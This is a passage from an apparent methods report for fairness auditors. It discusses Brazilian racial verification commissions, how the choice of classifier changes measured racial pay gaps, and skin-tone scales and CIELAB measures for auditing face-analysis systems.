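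This is weaker evidence of changed identity than it may seem. A woman who called herself morena in 1995 and parda in 2008 has adopted the official word, but she may have ticked pardo on the list both times. Much else changed in Brazil in those 13 years. The Brasília results matter more to an auditor because they suggest that the same person can identify differently on a form that awards a benefit than in an anonymous survey.

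### The case for commissions and the case against

The main argument for commissions is that discrimination in Brazil is based on appearance. *Cotas para pessoas pretas e pardas*, a leaflet from the Federal University of Pará (UFPA), tells candidates that they must look Black and that having the genes of Black people is not enough. On this view, someone whom everyone treats as white has not faced the harm the quota is meant to offset, whatever their ancestry.

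Supporters also point to the people who lose places to false claims. Before USP introduced commissions, a group of students and activists there recorded more than 1,000 complaints about wrongly occupied places, though these were not proven frauds, according to *Em defesa das cotas raciais e das comissões de heteroidentificação na USP* (Coligação de Coletivos Negros da USP, 2024). At the federal universities, the demand for checks came largely from Black movements and student collectives, according to *Seeing race like a state* (Moraes Dias da Silva, Daflon and Giraut, 2024).

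The argument for judging candidates by appearance depends on commission members seeing them as the rest of society does, which is less certain. Zeidan and colleagues describe a tension between the belief that everybody in Brazil knows who is black and the belief that members need training to tell. If training changes members' answers, they no longer see candidates as an untrained employer or police officer does. Society also has no single view for them to reproduce, since employers in the South were far less likely than those in the North to record similar workers as non-white. These differences can decide the case of a light-skinned pardo but matter little for a dark-skinned preto.

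Candidates also object to the inspection itself. Helena Oliveira, a 56-year-old social worker whom a commission refused in the first unified exam, told Lavocat that no prejudice she had met was as cruel as having to prove who she was. Campos, who represents her, said that candidates stood before the commission for a few seconds while its members recorded their votes. He is an interested party, but the 2025 instruction does prescribe silent inspection. Oliveira also says that other people have always seen her as negra, so she accepts the commission's criterion but disputes its decision. The rules exclude the past photographs and documents that might support her.

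### What an auditor can copy

Auditors who pay annotators to classify people have the same problem as a commission, but they usually think less about procedure. If they ask for a person's "race", each annotator has to decide whether to go by looks, surname or guesses about ancestry. The federal rules specify which evidence counts and which doesn't, and an auditor can do the same in a paragraph of instructions.

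Having several people judge separately is also worth copying, but an auditor should keep every vote. The federal form records 3–2 and 4–1 refusals the same way, although a candidate refused 3–2 is much closer to the boundary. With the separate votes, an auditor can recompute a gap between groups without the split cases and check whether it remains.

An auditor needs a rule for doubtful cases before seeing the results, but it need not be the commissions' rule. The commissions favour the candidate in these cases because a wrong refusal can deprive someone of a job. In an audit, always favouring self-identification would put more light-skinned pardos in the negro group, which could shrink or widen the measured gap between groups, depending on how the system treats them. It is safer to compute the gap twice, once with the doubtful cases in each group.

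An appeal is harder to arrange when the auditor has only photographs, but if people can be reached, the auditor can show them their labels and let them contest them. This requires recording a reason for each label, which the federal form does not do. A commission's decision is valid only for the competition in which it was made, so an auditor who reused it as a person's true race would be giving it more weight than the rules allow.

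## How much does measured inequality in Brazil change with the classification?

Commissions and employers classify individuals, but an audit reports averages, in which disagreements about individuals can cancel out. Brazilian researchers have tested whether this happens, mostly with pay data, and their results conflict. In one survey, the gap between brancos and pardos was 50% larger when interviewers, rather than respondents, chose the category. In another, one person in six changed their answer, but the gap stayed almost the same.

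### Interviewers and respondents in 1995

Telles and Lim (1998), in *Does it Matter Who Answers the Race Question?*, compared incomes in the 1995 Datafolha survey under the respondents' own classifications and the interviewers'. They used the 4,000 people who reported an income and whom the respondent and interviewer each classified as branco, pardo or preto. The survey recorded income only in five bands, and nearly half the sample fell in the lowest, so they used a regression that estimates income from the limits of each band. They controlled for sex, age, schooling, living in the poorer Northeast and living in a large city.

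With those controls, brancos earned 17% more than pardos when respondents classified themselves, and 26% more when interviewers did.

Almost all of the difference comes from about 500 people whom one classifier called branco and the other called pardo, some in each direction. The table compares their incomes with those of people whom both classifiers called pardo.

| Self-identification | Interviewer | People | Income |
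|---|---|---|---|
| Branco | Branco | 1,981 | 26% higher |
| Pardo | Branco | 248 | 26% higher |
| Branco | Pardo | 247 | 2% lower |
| Pardo | Pardo | 872 | baseline |

These percentages are calculated from the regression coefficients. In Telles and Lim's own table, the third group is 4% above the baseline, apparently because they added two percentages that they should have compounded. By either figure, that group earned about as much as other pardos.

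When respondents classify themselves, the 248 better-paid people count as pardos and raise the pardo average to about 6% above the baseline. The 247 worse-paid people count as brancos and lower the branco average to about 23% above the baseline. The ratio of the two averages is 1.23 / 1.06, which is a gap of 16%. When interviewers classify, the two groups switch categories. The branco average rises to 26% above the baseline, the pardo average falls to the baseline, and the gap is 26%. These four groups are therefore enough to reproduce both published figures to within a percentage point.

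The estimate for the 248 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 2% below the baseline to 62% above it. But adding all the mismatched groups to the model improved its fit by much more than chance would explain, so the evidence that the classifier matters is stronger than the evidence for how much it matters.

Telles and Lim conclude that researchers studying discrimination should prefer the interviewer's classification, because employers and customers also act on what they see. They add that it predicts income better than self-identification does. They partly accept another possible explanation for this, that interviewers judged borderline people by their clothes or speech, so some people looked white because they were well paid. Being seen as white may also raise a person's pay, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

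### Changing the question

In 1995, respondents and interviewers chose from the same list, but other comparisons also vary the categories. Bailey, Loveman and Muniz (2012), in *Measures of “Race” and the Analysis of Racial Inequality in Brazil*, compared six ways of recording race in one national sample. Whether Brazil had a white or a black majority depended on the method. Telles (2017), in *Multiple measures of ethnoracial classification in Latin America*, reports a later survey in which 6% of Brazilians said negro when asked to name their colour in their own words, while interviewers classified nearly 60% of the same sample as preto or pardo.

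Muniz (2012), in *Preto no branco?*, estimated from a 2002 national survey that only half of respondents would report the same colour under every method of collecting it.

Bailey and colleagues found, as Telles and Lim had, that racial gaps in earnings were larger when interviewers classified respondents. They used quantile regression, which estimates the gap at different points of the income distribution instead of one average, and found the largest gaps near the top. An average gap for the whole labour market may therefore not apply when auditing a system that screens for senior posts.

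Dropping the mixed-race category also changes measured inequality. Loveman, Muniz and Bailey (2012), in *Brazil in black and white?*, found that when people had to choose between white and black, Brazil looked both whiter and more unequal, because many of the better-paid people of mixed race chose white.

Whites can pull further ahead when people who earn less than the average white person join them, because the move can lower the average of the group they leave by a larger percentage than it lowers the white average. Suppose 50 whites earn 2,000 reais each, and of 50 pardos and pretos, ten earn 1,600 and forty earn 1,000. The second group averages 1,120, so whites earn 79% more. If the ten better-paid people now choose white, the white average falls to 1,933 and the other average to 1,000, so whites earn 93% more.

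An auditor who wants only two groups can avoid this by asking a census-style question and then combining pretos and pardos, which keeps those ten people in the non-white group.

In every question format that Loveman and colleagues compared, income differences between racial groups accounted for relatively little of Brazil's total income inequality. The average gap between groups can still be large, because incomes also vary greatly among whites and among non-whites.

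### When 16% of people change their answer

*Does race response shift impact racial inequality?* (Muniz and Bailey, 2022) provides the best evidence that classification matters little. It uses a government employment survey of Brazil's six largest metropolitan areas and links two answers about race, given nine months apart, for 400,046 people between 2002 and 2012. Of these people, 16% switched between white and non-white. Yet whites earned 1.77 times as much per hour as non-whites by the first answer and 1.78 times as much by the second.

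Their explanation is that the switches balanced. About 8.1% of the sample moved from non-white to white and 7.9% moved the other way. The two sets of people also had similar pay, as their totals show:

| First answer | Second answer | Share of sample | Average hourly pay (reais) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 49% | 12.2 |
| Non-white | White | 8% | 7.8 |
| White | Non-white | 8% | 7.7 |
| Non-white | Non-white | 35% | 6.2 |

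Each group lost some people and gained almost the same number of others with almost the same pay, so its average pay barely changed.

In 1995, too, nearly equal numbers of people crossed in each direction (248 and 247), but those whom interviewers moved into the branco group earned much more than those they moved out. The incomes have to match as well as the numbers for a gap to stay steady. Incomes probably matched in the later survey because Muniz and Bailey compared two answers to the same question, whereas Telles and Lim compared two kinds of classifier, who could use different criteria. Some of the 16% may not reflect a change of mind, because one person usually answered for the whole household, and it may not have been the same person both times.

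Muniz and Bailey then considered moves in only one direction. The ratio would have been 1.78 with only the moves towards white and 1.82 with only the moves towards non-white, so the balance between the two flows can't fully explain why it changed so little. The people who switched earned more than the typical non-white person and less than the typical white person, so counting them all as white lowers both averages. The non-white average drops from 6.5 to 6.2 reais and the white average from 11.5 to 11.1, and because each falls by 4 or 5%, the ratio barely changes.

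That result differs from the invented example above, in which one-way movement widened the gap, because the real switchers earned only about 25% more than the non-whites they left behind. The ten people who switched in the example earned 60% more.

An auditor might instead drop people with conflicting answers as unreliable. Among those who gave the same answer twice, whites earned 12.2 reais and non-whites 6.2, so the gap rises from 77% to 96%. It widens because the people dropped are in the middle of the pay range.

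Muniz and Bastos (2017), in *Classificatory volatility and (in)consistency of racial inequality*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider review of national data. They found that classification varies substantially with place and procedure but has little influence on the racial income gap. This is hard to reconcile with the 1995 result, though the disagreement may partly reflect different measures of the gap. A shift of nine percentage points is large relative to the 17% gap that remains after controls, but would be much less noticeable in a raw gap of 77%.

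In the metropolitan survey, the ratio of white to non-white pay fell from about 1.9 in 2002 to 1.6 in 2012, a real economic change far larger than any of the simulated switches could produce. However, Muniz and Bailey's result covers only nine months, so it is weak evidence about the slower shift towards darker categories that other surveys have found since 2010.

### Pay by employer, self-identification and skin tone

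Sant'Anna and colleagues compared the political candidates' pay by how the candidates identified themselves, how their employers classified them, and their skin tone. The table shows the percentage by which non-white workers earned less per hour than white workers, and by which workers earned less per hour if their skin was one standard deviation darker.

| Measure | No controls except year | Same age, sex, schooling and region | Same age, sex, schooling, firm and occupation |
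|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | 16.3 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Employer's classification | 14.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Skin tone, per standard deviation | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

These are differences in the logarithm of pay, which Sant'Anna and colleagues treat as percentages. This approximation is close for small gaps but less accurate for large ones.

Here self-identification gives the larger gap in every column but the last, the reverse of 1995. In the last column the two classifications differ by 0.2 points, no more than the standard error of either. An observer's classification therefore doesn't always produce a larger measured gap. One likely reason for the reversal is that employers' records contain more random error than the interviewers' judgements did, and random error shrinks the measured gap. An employer's entry may also be years old, whereas the interviewers classified respondents in person.

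These figures probably understate the gap in the workforce as a whole, because the raw pay gap between white and non-white workers, as employers classified them, was 10 percentage points smaller among the candidates than among other formal workers.

The skin-tone row gives the pay difference per standard deviation, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with the other two. Self-identified white and non-white candidates differed by an average of 0.62 standard deviations of skin tone. At 2.6% per standard deviation, that corresponds to a pay difference of only 1.6%, a tenth of the gap by self-identification. Errors in the photographs explain some of the shortfall. Telles reports that skin colour tended to predict inequality better than census categories did in surveys across Latin America, but interviewers in those surveys matched each person's face to a palette. They may have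 measured colour more accurately than software working from small portraits, or let signs of status influence their ratings.

Sant'Anna and colleagues also put both racial classifications into one regression, comparing workers within the same firm and occupation. Workers whose employers recorded them as non-white earned 1.7% less than others who identified the same way, and workers who identified as non-white earned 1.5% less than others whose employers recorded them the same way. Each classification therefore helps predict pay even when the other is known. But pay could partly influence how employers record race. Among job changers with the same skin tone, those who had earned more in their last job were less likely to be recorded as non-white in the next.

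### Pay per change in perceived race

The effect of skin tone on pay is hard to interpret on its own, since darker skin only sometimes changes how an employer classifies someone. A small effect could mean that employers treat people they see as non-white much like everyone else, or that skin tone rarely changes whom they see as non-white. Sant'Anna and colleagues propose a "perception-normalised disparity" to distinguish between these explanations.

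Let Δ be the difference in pay for each unit of some cue, here one standard deviation of skin tone. Let π be the change in the probability that the employer records the worker as non-white, for the same unit. Suppose that being seen as non-white changes pay by an amount β, and that the cue affects pay in no other way. One more unit of the cue then changes average pay by Δ = β × π, so

β = Δ / π.

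In the raw data, Δ is 2.6% and π is 11 percentage points. Take 100 workers, and another 100 whose skin is one standard deviation darker. Employers will record about 11 more of the second hundred as non-white, and the second hundred will earn 2.6% less on average. If the whole shortfall falls on those 11 people, each of them loses 2.6 / 0.11, or about 23.5%. The equivalent figure within the same firm and occupation is 8.0%, from a pay difference of about 0.5% and a change in classification of 6.8 points. (Dividing the rounded numbers gives 7.4%.)

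As controls are added, the figure first rises, reaching 34.8% when age, sex, schooling, region and industry are held constant. Men in this sample had darker skin than women and also earned more, so comparing men with men shows a larger penalty for dark skin. Comparing workers within a region also weakens the link between skin tone and the employer's entry. The estimate is divided by the strength of that link, so a weaker link makes it larger.

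Errors in measuring skin tone mostly cancel out in this method. Among candidates with several photographs, correcting for noise in the pictures raised the pay difference from 5.1% to 11.4% and the change in classification from 15.2 to 34.6 points, but the ratio of the two stayed at about 33%.

The classification method can also change a comparison between regions. Pay fell with darker skin by similar amounts in the North and the Southeast. But the same difference in skin tone changed the race employers recorded more than twice as much in the Southeast, so the pay penalty for a given change in perceived race was smaller there.

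This result depends on the assumption that skin tone affects pay only by changing the category the employer puts the worker in, which economists call an exclusion restriction. The assumption could fail if employers pay darker workers less even among those they regard as non-white, if customers treat darker workers worse, or if darker workers went to worse schools for the same number of years. In each case, the calculation would attribute a loss spread over all 100 workers to the 11 whose category changed, making the result too high.

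The raw 23.5% can't be the effect of being seen as non-white, because it compares people with different schooling in different parts of the country. The 8.0% is more defensible but still rests on the assumption, and Sant'Anna and colleagues treat the measure mainly as a way to put skin-tone gaps on a common scale. Even if the assumption held, the 8.0% would apply only to workers whose classification depends on skin tone. A measure based on names or hair could give a different result.

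The measure also doesn't show which classification to use. When the denominator is based on self-identification instead of the employer's entry, the raw figure is 16.8% and the strict figure is 4.8%.

### Why controls can hide part of a racial gap

The gap by employers' classification falls by 86% between the first and last columns of the table. The usual reading is that differences in schooling, region and job account for 86% of the gap, and that discrimination can account for at most the remaining gap of 2.1%. Sant'Anna and colleagues object that some of those controls also help determine who counts as white.

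Schooling is the clearest case. It makes workers more productive, so an auditor who leaves it out will attribute to race some pay differences that schooling explains. But employers are also more likely to see a graduate as white. Imagine a firm that regards all graduates as white and everyone else as non-white, and pays people it sees as white 10% extra. An auditor who compares workers with equal schooling will find no racial gap, because the firm sees them all as the same race, and will attribute the extra 10% to the degree.

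Real employers are far from this extreme. Among workers in the same job, schooling only modestly affects the race an employer records, and region affects it more. Adding region to the controls for age, sex and schooling cuts the pay gap from 10.3% to 5.4%. In the strictest comparison, the controls and skin tone together account for over 70% of the variation in recorded race. The 2.1% gap therefore depends on the remaining quarter or so, some of which is clerical error.

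The perception-normalised figure falls by only 66% between the same two comparisons, which Sant'Anna and colleagues take as a sign that the usual method attributes too much to productivity. That is plausible, but the strict figures of 8.0% and 2.1% could also differ for other reasons. Only the 8.0% figure is corrected for random error in the employer's records, and it is inflated if skin tone affects pay directly. The gaps with and without a control for schooling answer different questions, so an auditor should report both and say which controls might themselves affect how people are classified.

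### Which results hold across measures

White Brazilians earned more than non-white Brazilians under each of these classifications, both in 1995 and in the employment records of 2003 to 2015. The gap remained under either racial classification among people of the same age, sex and schooling who did the same job at the same firm. An auditor can therefore be confident about the direction of the gap without settling who should classify. The auditor can't be as confident about its size or about which classification makes it larger, because the 1995 interviewers' classifications and the later employers' classifications had opposite effects on the gap.

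The ranking of pardos above pretos is also less certain than the gap between either group and brancos. The historian Carl Degler argued that Brazil offered people of mixed race a "mulatto escape hatch" from the treatment that black people received. According to Telles and Lim, a study of 1976 survey data seemed to refute him, because pardos and pretos lagged behind brancos by similar amounts after adjusting for other characteristics. Telles and Lim's own results partly support his argument. Pretos earned 12% less than pardos when people classified themselves and 13% less when interviewers classified them. Pardos were therefore about two fifths of the way from pretos to brancos by self-identification and about a third of the way by interviewers' classification.

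Bailey and colleagues also found a larger wage penalty for pretos than for pardos. Among the political candidates, however, self-identified pretos earned only about 1% less than self-identified pardos. This comparison has no controls, and preto candidates were less likely than pardo candidates to live in the poorer Northeast and more likely to live in the Southeast. They may therefore earn less than pardos in the same region even though the national averages are nearly equal. Before pooling the two groups as negro, an auditor should check them separately, within regions if the data allow it.

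## What do skin-tone scales measure, and why use more than one dimension?

Many auditors of image-processing systems measure skin colour. This seems to avoid the dispute between the warehouse worker and his employer, because nobody has to decide whether he is pardo or branco. Auditors still have to choose a scale, and the one they have used most began as a way to predict how skin reacts to sunlight.

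### From race to skin type

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They thought race labels were suitable for auditing tools that predict reoffending, but saw two problems with using them for images. Skin colour varies widely within a racial category, so a test set of light-skinned Black Americans could miss errors on darker faces. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. They also looked at skin because default camera settings expose light skin better than dark.

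Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing test sets, in which about 80% and 86% of the people were light-skinned. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru called types I–III lighter and types IV–VI darker. The table shows the percentage of each group whose gender the systems got wrong.

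| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The lighter and darker groups also differed in where their portraits came from. About 97% of the darker faces came from African parliaments and 87% of the lighter ones from European parliaments, whose portraits tended to be sharper. To check whether picture quality explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at only the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included both groups. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in that subset and made no other errors.

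That makes picture quality an unlikely explanation. The audit showed which groups the errors affected, but it didn't establish whether skin colour caused them. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the systems' training data.

### What the common scales were built for

The Fitzpatrick scale dates from 1975. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, doctors used it to choose the first dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients with white skin. Patients answered questions about how their skin reacted to the sun, and their skin colour did not affect the result.

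The original scale had four types. Dermatologists later added type V for brown skin and type VI for dark skin, but *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* notes that these two are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin, not on burning and tanning like the first four. The scale makes its finest distinctions among people with light skin. An annotator with only a photograph can't see how someone tans, so they have to guess the type from colour, without standard colour samples to match.

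The Monk Skin Tone scale (MST) supplies samples of ten shades. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, designed it, and Google released it in 2022. Google's *A closer look at the research* describes ten shades as a compromise, because make-up ranges can have 40 or more but annotators would struggle to use that many reliably. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, a 2026 audit of image generators, describes MST as a way to cover more of the world's skin tones and to separate skin tone from racial types.

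*Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* compared MST with the Fitzpatrick scale and a 40-shade make-up palette in a survey of 2,214 people in the United States. Google reports that people felt MST represented them better than the Fitzpatrick scale did, and that its ten shades represented them no worse than the longer cosmetic ranges did. That is a good reason to use MST in a product where people pick their own shade, but an auditor needs to know whether the chosen shade matches the person's skin.

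The exact origin of the ten colours is also unclear. The Harvard Gazette (2022) reports that fieldwork in the United States and Brazil informed them, but Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, say the method for choosing them is not public.

Latin American surveys mostly use a palette from the Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America (PERLA). PERLA's *The Color Palette* describes eleven tones, which the researchers took from internet photographs and tested in the field. Interviewers match each respondent's face to one of the tones.

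Skin-tone ratings can reveal inequality that categories miss. One reason, according to Telles, who worked on the project, is that schooling can affect which category people choose. In the Dominican Republic, people who called themselves mulato tended to have the most schooling of any group, apparently because educated people were more willing to choose a stigmatised label. Categories also hide a lot of variation. Ratings of more than 80,000 people in 25 countries, summarised by VoxDev, show a wide range of skin tones among people who identify as mestizo.

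But the PERLA tones are not evenly spaced. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues measured each sample's lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white) in *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales*. Tones 10 and 11 are equally dark, and tone 3 is slightly lighter than tone 2. The largest step is between tones 5 and 6, where lightness drops from 65 to 50. In a set of American portraits they also studied, people of different races overlapped most at a lightness of about 60. This falls within the largest step, so the palette is coarsest where an auditor would most want detail.

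The same PERLA score can also refer to different colours. Wells (2026), in *Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS*, found two versions of the palette on university websites. Tones 1–3 in the official version are tones 2–4 in the other. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, now uses the eleven official tones plus one lighter tone. An auditor working with existing PERLA ratings should find out which palette the interviewers used.

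Each of these palettes follows a single path from light to dark, so each step fixes how red or yellow the skin is as well as how light. Adding more steps along the path would not remove this limit. Cook and colleagues made the single path explicit in a new scale by fitting a curve to 2,517 instrument readings of faces, predicting hue and colour strength from lightness, and using the predicted colours as samples. Someone whose skin is unusually red for its lightness has no matching sample on such a scale. L'Oréal's chart avoids this by arranging 66 samples in a grid, with eleven levels of darkness and six of undertone from pinkest to yellowest.

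### Three colour coordinates and two angles

To measure colour without a palette, researchers mostly use CIELAB, a system that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976. It describes a colour with three numbers:

- L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white.
- a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive).
- b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

The commission designed the system so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Human skin has positive a* and b* values because its colour contains both red and yellow.

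Many studies reduce these coordinates to one number, the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees.

ITA is the angle of a line on a graph with yellowness (b*) on the horizontal axis and lightness (L*) on the vertical axis. The line runs from the point L* = 50, b* = 0 to the skin reading, and a higher angle means lighter skin. *True to Tone?* (2026) lists the usual cut-offs as 55°, 41°, 28°, 10° and −30°, which give six classes from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

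The hue angle measures a different property, the balance between yellow and red:

h* = arctan(b* / a*), in degrees.

It is near 0° for pure red and 90° for pure yellow. The following two readings are invented.

| | L* | a* | b* | ITA | h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 62 | 10 | 18 | 33.7° | 60.9° |
| Person B | 62 | 16 | 18 | 33.7° | 48.4° |

Both people get the same ITA score, which falls in class III, because the formula doesn't include a*. Yet B's skin is visibly redder. The two readings are 6 units apart, more than the average distance of 3.5 units that Cook and colleagues found between the two sides of the same person's face.

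Less obviously, ITA changes with yellowness even when lightness stays the same. If A's b* were 12, the ITA would be 45.0° and A would move to the lighter class II. If it were 24, the ITA would be 26.6° and A would move to the darker class IV. Below L* = 50 the effect reverses, and yellower skin scores as lighter. A gap between ITA classes may therefore partly reflect differences in yellowness rather than lightness.

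Scientists devised ITA in 1991 to describe how white skin tans, and they acknowledged that other populations would also need a*. Cook and colleagues add that the formula's fixed value of 50 has no theoretical justification. Researchers often treat the six ITA classes as Fitzpatrick types, but the formula does not account for sunburn, and ITA scores correlate poorly with experts' Fitzpatrick labels.

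### Lightness and hue in an audit

In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) proposed auditing image systems with L* and h* together. They chose L* over ITA because ITA and h* are both calculated from b*, so the two measures would overlap.

Part of their argument comes from the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits of people who stated their own ethnicity. Lightness alone separates the Black and white faces well, which helps explain why American researchers were content with it. It separates the other groups much less well. Asian faces, for example, lie mostly on the yellow side, while white and Latino faces of the same lightness vary more in hue. A developer who checked only for a range from light to dark could meet that target with Black and white faces alone.

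To score a photograph, software marks the pixels that show skin and converts them to CIELAB. It sorts these pixels into five clusters of similar colour and finds the most common lightness (L*) and hue angle (h*) in each. It drops the two darkest clusters, which tend to be shadow or beard, and averages the values from the other three, weighted by cluster size. The result is the skin's apparent colour in that picture, which also depends on the light and the camera. Thong and colleagues accept this because the apparent colour is what an image system receives.

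They then divided faces into four cells, using cut-offs from earlier work on skin measurement. Faces with L* above 60 counted as light and those below it as dark, while faces with h* above 55° counted as yellow and those below it as red. The table shows the percentage of images in each cell for two large collections of face photographs that developers use to train and test models.

| Dataset | Light-red | Light-yellow | Dark-red | Dark-yellow |
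|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 images) | 46.95 | 27.48 | 19.28 | 6.29 |
| FFHQ-Ageing (70,000 images) | 52.82 | 13.44 | 29.06 | 4.68 |

FFHQ has a larger share of dark faces than the other dataset (34% against 26%) but a smaller share of dark-yellow faces, a difference that a lightness scale alone would miss. Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced dark-yellow faces at about the same low rate, under 5%. Thong and colleagues call these faces under-represented, which is plausible, but they don't report how common each combination of lightness and hue is in any real population. The shares also depend on the 55° hue threshold.

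#### Cropping and face verification

Their next test used a Twitter algorithm that decides which part of a picture to keep in a thumbnail. They showed it 22,500 pairs built from 739 of the Chicago portraits and gave each face an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses. The ratings implied that a light face would beat a dark one 60.7% of the time, and a red face would beat a yellow one 58.3% of the time. Light-red faces rated highest and dark-yellow faces lowest, with no significant difference between light-yellow and dark-red faces.

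This is good evidence of a gap by hue, but weak evidence that hue itself caused it. Asian faces are mostly on the yellow side, so any other feature that made the algorithm pass over Asian faces would also lower the average for yellow skin.

Thong and colleagues also tested three face-verification models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. They used 1,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

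| Model | All light | All dark | Light-red | Light-yellow | Dark-red | Dark-yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 95.52 | 94.39 | 96.12 | 94.82 | 92.55 | 96.77 |
| FaceNet | 94.55 | 94.04 | 95.61 | 93.30 | 93.17 | 95.16 |
| Dlib | 94.41 | 93.68 | 94.83 | 93.90 | 94.41 | 92.74 |

An auditor who compared only light and dark skin would find ArcFace about one point worse on dark skin. Adding hue shows that ArcFace's best and worst results are both for dark skin, about four points apart. Dlib has the opposite order, scoring lower on dark-yellow skin than on dark-red skin.

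These differences rest on very few errors. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 161 dark-red pairs and 124 dark-yellow pairs, in which ArcFace got 12 dark-red and 4 dark-yellow pairs wrong and Dlib got 9 wrong in each group. ArcFace's four-point difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily be chance, and Dlib's smaller difference is even weaker evidence. The table illustrates how a light–dark comparison could hide a problem, but it doesn't establish that these models have one.

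Thong and colleagues write that all three models do better on red skin than on yellow, but their ArcFace figures seem to be swapped. They print 95.36% for red and 95.07% for yellow, while the same arithmetic on the four cells gives about 95.07% for red and 95.35% for yellow.

The models are old as well. FaceNet dates from 2015 and ArcFace from 2019, so their scores say little about face recognition in 2026.

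#### Changing the colour of the same face

A more direct test is to change the skin colour and keep the face. Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make the skin in 30,000 celebrity portraits lighter, darker, redder or yellower, then submitted the portraits to commercial systems that detect smiles and predict gender.

Redder skin made the systems more likely to classify a face as smiling. Microsoft's accuracy on unsmiling faces fell from 80.8% to 69.8%, and Amazon's from 93.7% to 86.4%. Lighter skin had a smaller effect in the same direction. Changes in hue had almost no effect on gender classification, but lighter skin lowered Amazon's accuracy on men from 94.8% to 90.7% because the system classified more of them as women.

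An audit that measured only skin lightness would have missed most of the problem with smile detection. However, the generator sometimes changed the background or the direction of the eyes along with the skin, which weakens the experiment. If reddening a face also slightly lifted the corners of the mouth, a change in the smile detectors' output would have been justified. The edits for lightness and hue also have no common unit, so the sizes of their effects are only roughly comparable.

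Auditors have since used CIELAB measurements alongside racial categories. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses both to find differences in skin tone that a count of images by race would miss.

### Where to divide a continuous colour

Skin colour has no natural boundaries, but most audit statistics require groups. If the cut-off is a lightness (L*) of 60, faces at 59 and 61 fall in different groups although they look almost the same, and the face at 61 is grouped with one at 85.

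Combining skin types into broad groups can hide the highest error rates. MIT News reports that in *Gender Shades*, two of the systems misclassified 46.5% and 46.8% of the women with type VI skin, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The published error rates for all darker-skinned women were at most 35%. Buolamwini and Gebru combined the types because labels assigned from photographs could easily be off by one type.

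Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, let the data choose the cut-offs. The auditor decides how many groups to have. Their method, FairGroups, then tries every set of cut-offs on a grid and keeps the one with the largest value of

Σ w_k (p_k − p)²,

where w_k is group k's share of the people, p_k is the share of that group who get a yes, and p is the share of everyone who gets a yes. The sum is large when sizeable groups are far from the average.

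With two groups, the formula reduces to w(1 − w) × gap², where w is either group's share of the people. Suppose one cut-off separates the darkest 10% of people, with a gap of 30 percentage points, and another separates the darkest 40%, with a gap of 20 points. The first scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.0081 and the second scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.0096, so FairGroups picks the second. The weighting keeps a few unusual people from forming a group, but it can also merge a small, badly treated group into a larger one. An auditor concerned about people with the darkest skin should allow more groups or check their results separately.

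Shilova and colleagues tried the method on 84,602 photographs of women, with a model trained to predict which women annotators had called attractive. They picked this label for illustration and acknowledge that it is biased. The standard cut-offs, L* = 60 and h* = 55°, produced four groups, only one of which was clearly disadvantaged. FairGroups also produced four groups, but two were disadvantaged. The second was about 20 points below average, while the corresponding group under the standard cut-offs looked close to average.

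A method that searches for the largest differences will find some even in random noise. Shilova and colleagues therefore applied the cut-offs from these photographs to a second collection. The sum above was 0.102 with those cut-offs, 0.105 with cut-offs chosen on the second collection itself, and 0.082 with the standard ones. This suggests that the cut-offs did not just fit noise in the first collection, although the outcomes in both collections were the same model's predictions. An auditor with one dataset can get similar protection by choosing the cut-offs on half of it and measuring the gap on the other half.

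Groups chosen this way suit one system and one task, so results from different audits aren't comparable unless the auditor also reports fixed cut-offs. It may be simpler to plot the error rate against L* and h* so readers can see where it rises. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) keeps the ITA of every pixel instead of a single score per image, because uneven colour within a patch of skin may affect how well software outlines a lesion.

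### What skin colour leaves out

Two people with identical L*, a* and b* values can have different hair, noses and lips, and others may classify them differently as a result. For example, straightened hair can change how a Brazilian verification commission sees a candidate. A colour reading also doesn't measure class, ancestry or whether the person identifies as pardo.

Khan and colleagues point to research linking darker skin to less schooling, lower pay and more frequent imprisonment, but say that the social meaning of hue, such as pink or yellow undertones, remains unclear. The case for measuring hue is therefore strongest for systems that process images, because a change in redness can alter their output whether or not people attach meaning to it. The case is weaker for auditing discrimination by employers, unless there is evidence that they treat redder and yellower skin differently.

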